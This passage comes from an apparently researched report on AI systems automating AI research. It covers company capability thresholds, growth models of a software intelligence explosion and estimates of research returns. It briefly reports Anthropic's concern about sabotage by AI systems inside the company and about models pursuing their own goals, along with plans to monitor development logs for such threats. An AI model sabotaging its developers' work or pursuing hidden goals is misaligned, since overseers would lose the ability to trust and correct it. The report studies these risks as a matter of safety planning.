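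Amodei's view of jobs differs more clearly from the "sonic boom". As long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, he argued, people become more productive at the other 10%, and that part grows until it employs almost everyone. The drop-in remote worker, by definition, does the other 10% too. For that case Amodei relied on comparative advantage, the principle that even if AI is better at everything, people can still find work where their relative disadvantage is smallest. This holds while AI is expensive or scarce. He expected it to keep people employed until a little after the country of geniuses arrives, and then to fail.

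### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of the company's voluntary rules, took effect on October 15. It named dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and stated which safeguards the company would need once a model reached them. A model would cross the new threshold for AI research by either fully automating the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which the company would judge on representative tasks, or causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

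Anthropic's job-based trigger combines the drop-in remote worker with the automated AI researcher, because it describes a remote worker whose job is AI research. Aschenbrenner had told readers not to picture junior interns, but Anthropic chose a junior employee because it wanted a warning before progress became too fast to control. The difficulty is that a company hires a new researcher partly for what that person will be able to do a year later, which the trigger's "representative tasks" don't measure.

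Anthropic defined the acceleration more precisely, by multiplying three yearly rates for 2018 to 2024:

| Source of progress | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.2 times |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 times |
| Improvements after training | 3 times |
| Effective scaling | About 35 times |

The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, a 35 × 35-fold increase that Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The third row covers much of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, which he left out of his count. Anthropic included a figure for it, labeled as an informal estimate.

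If computing power kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to more than double in speed to double the overall pace. Algorithms and improvements after training together gave a gain of 2.8 × 3, or 8.4 times a year. To reach 35² with computing power still growing 4.2 times, they would have to give about 290 times, which is about 2.7 years of software progress in one year. That is slightly below the second stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, so the threshold would be reached long before his tenfold speed-up.

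A model over the threshold would need at least enough security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. Anthropic expected to also require protection against governments and a strong argument about the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. It put off the details until a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Four hours is within Anthropic's range, although its definition gave no success rate.

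### Which research tasks would fall first

How soon a model could replace a junior researcher depends on what researchers do. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full report of the Epoch AI interviews, classifies this work in detail. The eight participants came from companies, non-profits and universities, and had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Owen asked them about their daily work, how much of it AI might automate, and tests for measuring this. Britain's AI Safety Institute funded the project.

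| Owen's rating | Tasks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to automate | Writing prototype code, debugging, watching over training runs | These take a lot of time, and people can easily check a bug fix |
| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making code efficient, organizing training across many chips | Participants disagreed about how routine the work is, or models had little relevant training data |
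| Harder to automate | Choosing a research direction, having new ideas, interpreting results | These need deep reasoning in new situations |

All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on engineering. Owen then showed them two tasks that testers were developing. In one, an agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to find a timing error in code for Nvidia chips. One participant said a model able to do the first task would automate 60% of their time. Another said such a model would save hours or days in a project of many months. Six thought agents able to pass such tests would speed up their work significantly, and six doubted that agents would pass them soon.

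Eight people are too few to show how common any of these views was, but they were right about the order of automation. According to Forethought, OpenAI employees were saying by the end of 2024 that o1 had submitted changes to the company's code, and Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. AI can generate a quarter of the code without replacing a quarter of a researcher's working hours, so these reports are better evidence of where automation started than of how far it had gone.

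The ranking also shows why the word "fully" in Anthropic's definition is demanding. A model that did all the coding and debugging would take over most of a junior researcher's hours but still not meet the threshold if it misread results. Owen cites a larger survey in which AI researchers tended to agree that their occupation was one of the harder ones to automate fully, but Aschenbrenner thought the opposite. People probably overrate the difficulty of their own jobs, but Aschenbrenner was also describing his own circle's work.

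### The lines OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew

Google DeepMind had published comparable thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The lower threshold was a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The higher threshold was a model that could automate the whole AI research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour. In February 2025 the company changed one threshold to AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the other to a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost as the team.

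OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed fully autonomous AI research under its most serious level of "model autonomy". In April 2025 the company made self-improvement a separate category. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024.

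The companies thus agreed on the danger but set their thresholds at different speeds. Anthropic's 2024 threshold works out to about 2.7 times the normal pace of software progress, Google DeepMind's first example was three times, and OpenAI's "Critical" level is a fivefold speed-up of whole model generations. All three are below Aschenbrenner's factor of ten. OpenAI's "High" level is the easiest to reach because a model can meet it by being a good assistant, without replacing anyone.

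### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's repeated revisions to its threshold. In March 2025 the company split the two triggers into separate levels, placing the entry-level researcher trigger below the dramatic acceleration trigger. That May it wrote that the danger at the lower level came mostly from sabotage by AI systems inside the company rather than theft of the model weights.

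By July 2026 the definition no longer included the entry-level researcher. The job-based trigger was now a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration trigger still required two years of progress in one, but Anthropic had added conditions. Progress had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it had seen without such help. Automation had to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend had to look likely to accelerate further. The threshold would not be met if AI did much of the research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

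Anthropic also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development when capabilities ran far ahead of safety. It argued that if one company stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. A footnote in the 2024 policy already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate protection, and the new policy made this idea central. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model.

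These rules were first seriously tested in the second half of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, and METR separately estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI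 in 2027* (2026).

On November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra interpreted the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She worked at METR by then, but not on these reviews. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

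The policy allows this kind of judgement because its acceleration trigger applies to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". That wording makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for the benchmark will act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it had withheld forecasts from METR's public report.

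Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to carry out its own plans, but not to pause. Those plans are to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, do ambitious research on security, test its models' behaviour systematically, and produce regular risk reports. Under the 2024 version, the same judgement would have triggered required safeguards. In exchange, the 2026 version added outside reviewers, without whom nobody outside the company would have known how close the judgement was.

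### The documents side by side

*Situational Awareness* is the only one of these documents that includes the full argument from chips to copies to the speed of research. The companies' rules define the capability more carefully but leave out the number of copies, even though a thousand copies of a system that matches one researcher would have very different effects from a hundred million.

| Document | Capability | Copies and speed | Computing power | Left unstated |
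|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Any remote job, for weeks at a time; the whole job of an AI researcher | 100 million human-equivalents, or fewer and faster copies | Tens of millions of A100-equivalents, half of them for experiments | Acceptable error rate, amount of supervision, cost of a worker |
| Owen, August 2024 | Separate research tasks, with engineering first | Not stated | A possible obstacle, with no figure | When a model could do the whole job |
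| Amodei, October 2024 | Better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, on tasks of up to weeks | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | The cluster that trained the model | Number of chips, share needed for experiments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, or two years of progress in one | Not stated | Effective compute growing about 1,000 times in a year | Cost of the automated researcher, choice of test tasks |
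| Anthropic, July 2026 | The jobs of all its research staff, or a doubled rate of progress | Enough to replace the staff | No figure; at most about five times the cost of the staff | How to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips and people |

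## Growth models of a software intelligence explosion, 2025

The companies' safety rules treated automated researchers as a warning sign but did not cover how fast AI would progress afterwards. Aschenbrenner had made a rough calculation of that speed. In 2025, other researchers modeled it with a standard equation from growth economics and looked for the equation's parameter values in the history of software. Work that spring also defined the automated researcher more precisely than the 2024 writing had.

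### The researcher milestone splits

In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Such a system can do every task in AI research, from forming a hypothesis to testing the finished model, so it could replace any remote research worker at the companies building the most advanced AI. Aschenbrenner had pictured an AI that could do his own job or a friend's, whereas ASARA covers the work of the whole research staff, leaving no human task to limit the pace.

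The definition does not limit how much computing power the system may use. Eth and Davidson allowed that the first such system might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expected this stage to be short because they estimated that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was halving about every six months. At that rate a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so the stage is short only if research has already sped up a good deal by that stage.

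A month later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) split the milestone into a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. In its month-by-month scenario, an imaginary company called OpenBrain builds the coder in March 2027. The coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at such a company can do, much faster and more cheaply. A cheap remote worker follows in July, and the AI researcher, which can do all of AI research, comes later that year.

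Aschenbrenner had argued the opposite, that the general remote worker would arrive soon after the automated researcher. In the scenario, the coder and the researcher are separate steps because of "research taste", the judgement about what to study next and which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected taste to be hard to train because feedback is slow and there is less data. Most office jobs need less of it than AI research does, so firms could plausibly buy a useful remote worker before any AI outdid the best researchers.

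The scenario measures speed with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in computing power, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered about half of AI progress. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 with the superhuman coder. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 by mid-2026, a range that includes the scenario's figure for that year.

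The fourfold gain looks small given the amount of labour that produces it. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of the coder, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. By Davidson's rule of 1/(1−*x*), a company would get a fourfold gain if coding had taken three-quarters of its research time and now took none. More coders would not increase the gain further, because the remaining quarter is not coding.

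A multiplier compares two speeds and does not change how much there is to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but if humans would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI would run out after 18 to 37 days.

In a comment on the AI newsletter Interconnects, a reader who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely restated the scenario's reasoning. Once superhuman coders exist, people working without AI might need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. At four times the human pace, that work would take 15 months, but the scenario fits it into less than a year because the multiplier keeps rising as the AI improves. When the group published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their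 median forecasts were later, and Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they moved the median a year and a half later.

### A loop made of research papers

The scenario assumes that faster research produces better researchers, who speed up research again. Eth and Davidson used a toy example to show that this loop can also slow down. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the number of chips stays fixed. After the first two papers, the AI needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two copies. Each further doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies again, but takes more papers than the last because the easy discoveries are gone.

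If each doubling of the AI workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before, the workforce still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer. The first takes two papers, which one copy writes in two months. The second takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four copies write in four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the total for any number of doublings never exceeds eight months.

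The turning point comes when each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many papers as the last. The larger workforce then exactly makes up for the harder problems, and efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same two forces with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the productivity of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied it to AI in 2024, and Chan and colleagues used it in 2026. With "^" marking a power, it reads

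dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, for example how much work a chip can do with it. E is research effort, k is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among many people. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it only about 1.4 times if λ is 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes that team twice as long as the last.

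Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose first that people do the research and that their number grows steadily. The growth rate of software quality, A, stays constant only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, where E is research effort. This happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. Dividing the historical growth rate of software quality by that of research effort therefore gives a quick estimate of *r*.

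Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = c × A, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (*r* > 1), the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

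Software quality translates exactly into research effort only when A measures inference efficiency, the work a company gets from its chips when it runs a finished model. Better training algorithms usually give a company a more capable model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assumed that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, though they called this "potentially questionable". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, pointed out that the equation therefore describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He considered it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter. But nobody knows how to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Millions of copies of GPT-2 would contribute nothing, and a single researcher of unusual ability might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

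### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency improves through better software alone. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, which they rounded up to nine.

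| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Pace at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress that used to take a year takes five weeks, and the software is 512 times better than at the start. Without acceleration, it would have become about 14 times better. Even this explosion, a gain of 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), is much slower than Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs in a year.

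The main reason is the starting pace. Chan and colleagues started at the 2026 pace, as if millions of automated researchers at first only kept progress going. Eth and Davidson guessed that software would already be doubling every month when ASARA arrived. With the same exponents and a first doubling of one month, the nine doublings take less than four months. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that training efficiency grows about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine take 29 months.

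The exponents matter as much as their ratio, so an estimate of *r* alone does not give a timetable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which could happen only if the added researchers made their colleagues more productive. Ho and Whitfill, who made these estimates, called such a value unrealistic. They attributed it to limited data, from which λ and β cannot be reliably estimated separately, and hoped that the ratio was more reliable. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

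### Why the curve does not reach infinity

If the doublings in the example continued to shorten, an unlimited number of them would fit into about 19 months. The example becomes unrealistic before then, because software can only improve so far. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after ASARA before reaching effective limits. In the example, the first 6 orders of magnitude take nearly 19 months, and the next 10 take less than three days.

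Ord doubted that anyone in the field takes the infinite value literally. He compared the curve to exponential growth in biology, which describes a young population well but fails once it becomes crowded. An accelerating curve could likewise fit AI progress over many orders of magnitude before reaching some limit. The returns must eventually fall below 1, since a fixed set of chips has a maximum speed and can run only a finite number of programs. Nobody knows how far away that point is, but Eth and Davidson argued that it is probably some way above human ability. By their figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and productive adulthood, while companies in early 2025 were already training models with close to 10²⁶. Companies will probably use far more than that to train the first ASARA, so there should be plenty of room to make learning more efficient.

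The equation also assumes that every improvement is available immediately, when in practice someone has to train or update a model before it can help with research. Ord called the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He showed that progress cannot reach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stayed at, say, one month, each generation could be far better than the last and growth could be extremely fast, but progress would remain finite at every date.

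Training runs that last several months are the obvious reason for a long generation time. Eth and Davidson thought, as Aschenbrenner did, that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. If the first run after ASARA takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each is 25% shorter. Using efficiency gains this way leaves less for making the model more capable, so progress accelerates more slowly. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the period between ASARA and superhuman AI up to three times as long.

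Ord also questioned the use of a power of A in the equation. Economists use this form because it is convenient, but under it any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. If software instead improves at a rate of A × log(A), it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Such a curve is hard to distinguish from a power with an exponent slightly above 1 in historical software data, so a measured *r* a little above 1 is weak evidence for the most extreme kind of explosion.

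### What happens when r is below 1

Eth and Davidson also worked out a case with *r* at 0.7. One doubling of software quality then requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of all the research ever done, which multiplies it by 2.69. Each doubling therefore takes 2.69 times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. The growth equation gives the same result with λ = 1 and β = 1.43. The table compares this with two other values of *r*, with the first doubling taking a month in each case.

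| Doubling | Days when *r* = 0.7 | Days when *r* = 1 | Days when *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 150 | 73 |

Even in the slowest case, software becomes about 32 times better in ten months. Forethought estimated that the best AI systems in early 2025 were improving by a similar amount each year from all sources, including new chips and larger budgets. The second year would add only about two more doublings. A government that froze the supply of chips when ASARA arrived would still face roughly a year of progress at the early 2025 pace, with systems that could already do all of AI research.

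Eth and Davidson also tried a more extreme start, with a first doubling of three days and *r* at 0.9. They calculated 30 doublings in the first year, which they equated with about five years of progress at the existing pace. The second year would bring a year and a half's worth, and the third about one. This resembles the level effect in Aschenbrenner's essay, a large early gain followed by slower progress. In the first few months, the value of *r* matters less than the initial speed of progress.

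These examples set λ to 1, which leaves out the inefficiency of working in parallel. With a lower λ and the same *r*, slowdowns would be gentler and accelerations weaker, so the outer two columns would move closer to the middle one.

### Estimates from chess engines and paper counts

Most of the estimates of *r* come from Epoch AI. The first set appeared in May 2024, and Aschenbrenner cited it a few weeks later. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared methods for fitting the Jones equation to data and applied them to several kinds of software.

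Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop in public. The developers estimate how much each change adds to the engine's playing strength. They also know how much strength extra computing time adds, so Erdil and colleagues could express each improvement as a reduction in computation. To measure research effort, the researchers counted the tests that developers had run on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the threshold of 1 just over one standard error away.

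For other software they had only one number to explain, the average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published relevant papers, and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and shifts it towards those that fit the data. A single data point shifts the range only a little, so the starting range strongly influences the answer. In all four fields the central estimate was above 1, but none of the results was statistically significant.

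Ho and Whitfill repeated this method in November 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The lower ends of the other two are 0.73 and 0.38.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure, because paper counts miss most of the work inside AI companies. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold a year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third, which puts *r* at about 0.96.

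| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central value of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method of optimization | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
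| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic puzzles | Authors of papers | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | Number of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | About 0.96 |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Programmers and computer science degrees | About 4 |

Epoch AI gave the chess result the most weight because its data were best. Forethought preferred computer vision because the chess estimate used versions of Stockfish that did not depend on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Both choices are reasonable. The chess figure has the further advantage of measuring the computation needed to run a program, as the equation requires, while the vision figure measures the computation needed to train one.

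The estimate in the last row of the table is the weakest. Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28% a year, across many kinds of algorithm, by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and degrees. They warned readers not to rely on the result. Nearly half of those kinds of algorithm had hardly improved.

All these values are high compared with those for other research, except in computer hardware. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI found an *r* of about 0.25, so ideas there get harder to find much faster than the workforce grows. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, although he counted spending on machines as well as people.

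### Why r may be lower or higher

The main reason to distrust the high values is that computing power grew over the same years, a problem that also weakened Aschenbrenner's rough calculation. New hardware allowed more experiments and also made new ideas useful. The Transformer gives large gains only when trained with a lot of computing power, so researchers limited to the chips of 2012 would have gained little from it. Each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, but scale would stay the same during a software intelligence explosion.

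The mismatch between training and running could also make *r* look too high. If a new method produces an equally good model that is half the size, running it takes half the computation, and training it takes a quarter, because under the Chinchilla scaling laws a smaller model also needs less text. If every improvement were of this kind, training efficiency would grow twice as fast as inference efficiency, and an *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 for training would be only 0.6 to 0.95 for the number of copies. Eth and Davidson thought this was too pessimistic, since other methods reduce the computation needed to run a model but not to train it. In image recognition, OpenAI had found that efficiency doubled every 15 months for running models and every 16 months for training them.

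Other errors make *r* look too low. The estimates cover only the main training run, leaving out later improvements such as training on human feedback and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought judged that counting these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, citing Anthropic's informal estimate that they contributed about as much as better training algorithms. It thought new abilities might raise *r* by up to another factor of two, and its best guess became 1 to 4. The second doubling is hard to check because companies often turn a saving in training into a more capable model, so the same progress could be counted twice. Eth and Davidson acknowledged this risk when they discussed the speed of software progress.

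The choice of whose research to count can raise or lower *r*. Language models use ideas from computer vision, such as residual connections, and OpenAI's staff use ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill thought that university research had probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise *r*. But a measure that is too broad would add people whose work never helped. Erdil and colleagues found that for many technologies, no equation using an available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than one in which effort has no effect.

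Both groups then tried to correct for a fixed stock of chips. Forethought lowered its best-guess range for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if people did nothing to prevent it. Ho and Whitfill's correction was larger. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and extra labour can only partly replace it, the effective value of *r* is a third of the measured one. Their range of 1.2–1.9 then falls to 0.4–0.63, which gives a slowdown in the growth equation.

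The correction matters more than any of the differences between fields, and historical data cannot settle it, because labour and computing power grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed experiments. Randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes could show how much software progress depends on the budget. Other trials could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or how much of the progress comes from better data. One reader objected that it would be more useful to study the tasks that AI still can't do, such as learning on the job. Ho and Whitfill noted that very few organisations can pay for the training runs needed to test methods at the scale of the leading models.

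## Limits from computing power and parallel work, studied in 2025 and 2026

Until someone runs the experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed, researchers can only estimate from theory and past spending how much 100 million automated researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, and partly on how much of the work must happen in sequence because later steps need earlier results.

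### What σ does to a million-fold workforce

Suppose a company's research input combines labour, L, and experiment compute, K, with equal weights. The standard formula is

research input = (½ × L^s + ½ × K^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

L and K both start at 1, so the research input is also 1. Labour then rises a million-fold, as Aschenbrenner expected, while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, s is −1 and the formula gives 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 1,000,000 + ½), or almost exactly 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, or 1,000. If σ is 2, s is ½ and the formula gives (½ × 1,000 + ½)², or about 250,000.

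| σ | Research input after a million-fold rise in labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.77 | About 10 | About 10 |
| 0.9 | About 90 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | About 250,000 | No limit |

If progress is proportional to research input and the inputs have equal weights, Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up corresponds to a σ of about 0.77, though he didn't use σ himself. The matching σ is about 0.87 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and about 0.5 if it has only a tenth. Duplicated work raises the matching σ. If doubling the research input speeds progress up only 1.4 times, a tenfold speed-up needs a hundredfold input, which requires a σ of about 0.9 with equal weights.

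With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.77, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research input by about 7, so Aschenbrenner could have overestimated the workforce by a factor of 1,000 and still been right about most of the speed-up.

Forethought quotes a post in which Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly labour and experiments depend on each other in AI research. Epoch AI noted that inputs often complement one another elsewhere in the economy and thought this should count as evidence about AI research.

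### Two opposite estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company minimizes the cost of its research input, so it uses more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that response is σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative wages leads to 2% more compute per employee.

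The first version of the model uses employees and raw compute as its two inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily in this version.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

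number of frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If research compute equals training compute and a test at one-thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 experiments. By this count, experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they have no substitute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments also rises.

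Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on parts of the data and with other methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
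| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They described the results as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the first column is on the other side of 1, by about one standard error. In the example with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would turn a million-fold rise in labour into a 70-fold rise in research input, well above the tenfold speed-up. A σ slightly below 1 would therefore still allow a very large burst of progress before compute stopped it.

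The data are limited. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings. Research compute is the least reliable figure. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

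### How large a useful experiment has to be

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when software progress would become explosive on fixed chips, and the condition changes sharply at a σ of 1. Above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that *r*, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. At exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. Below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

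These conditions treat experiments as a fixed quantity of raw computation, but one of Aschenbrenner's replies on compute was that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of software quality doubled both the number of copies and the number of experiments they could run, research input would double whatever σ was, and an *r* above 1 would be enough again. This reply fails in the second version, because better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest training run by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A company whose algorithms become 100 times more efficient can run 100 times as many tests on a model like last year's. If it puts the same gain into a more capable model, a full-size test of that model takes as many chips as before.

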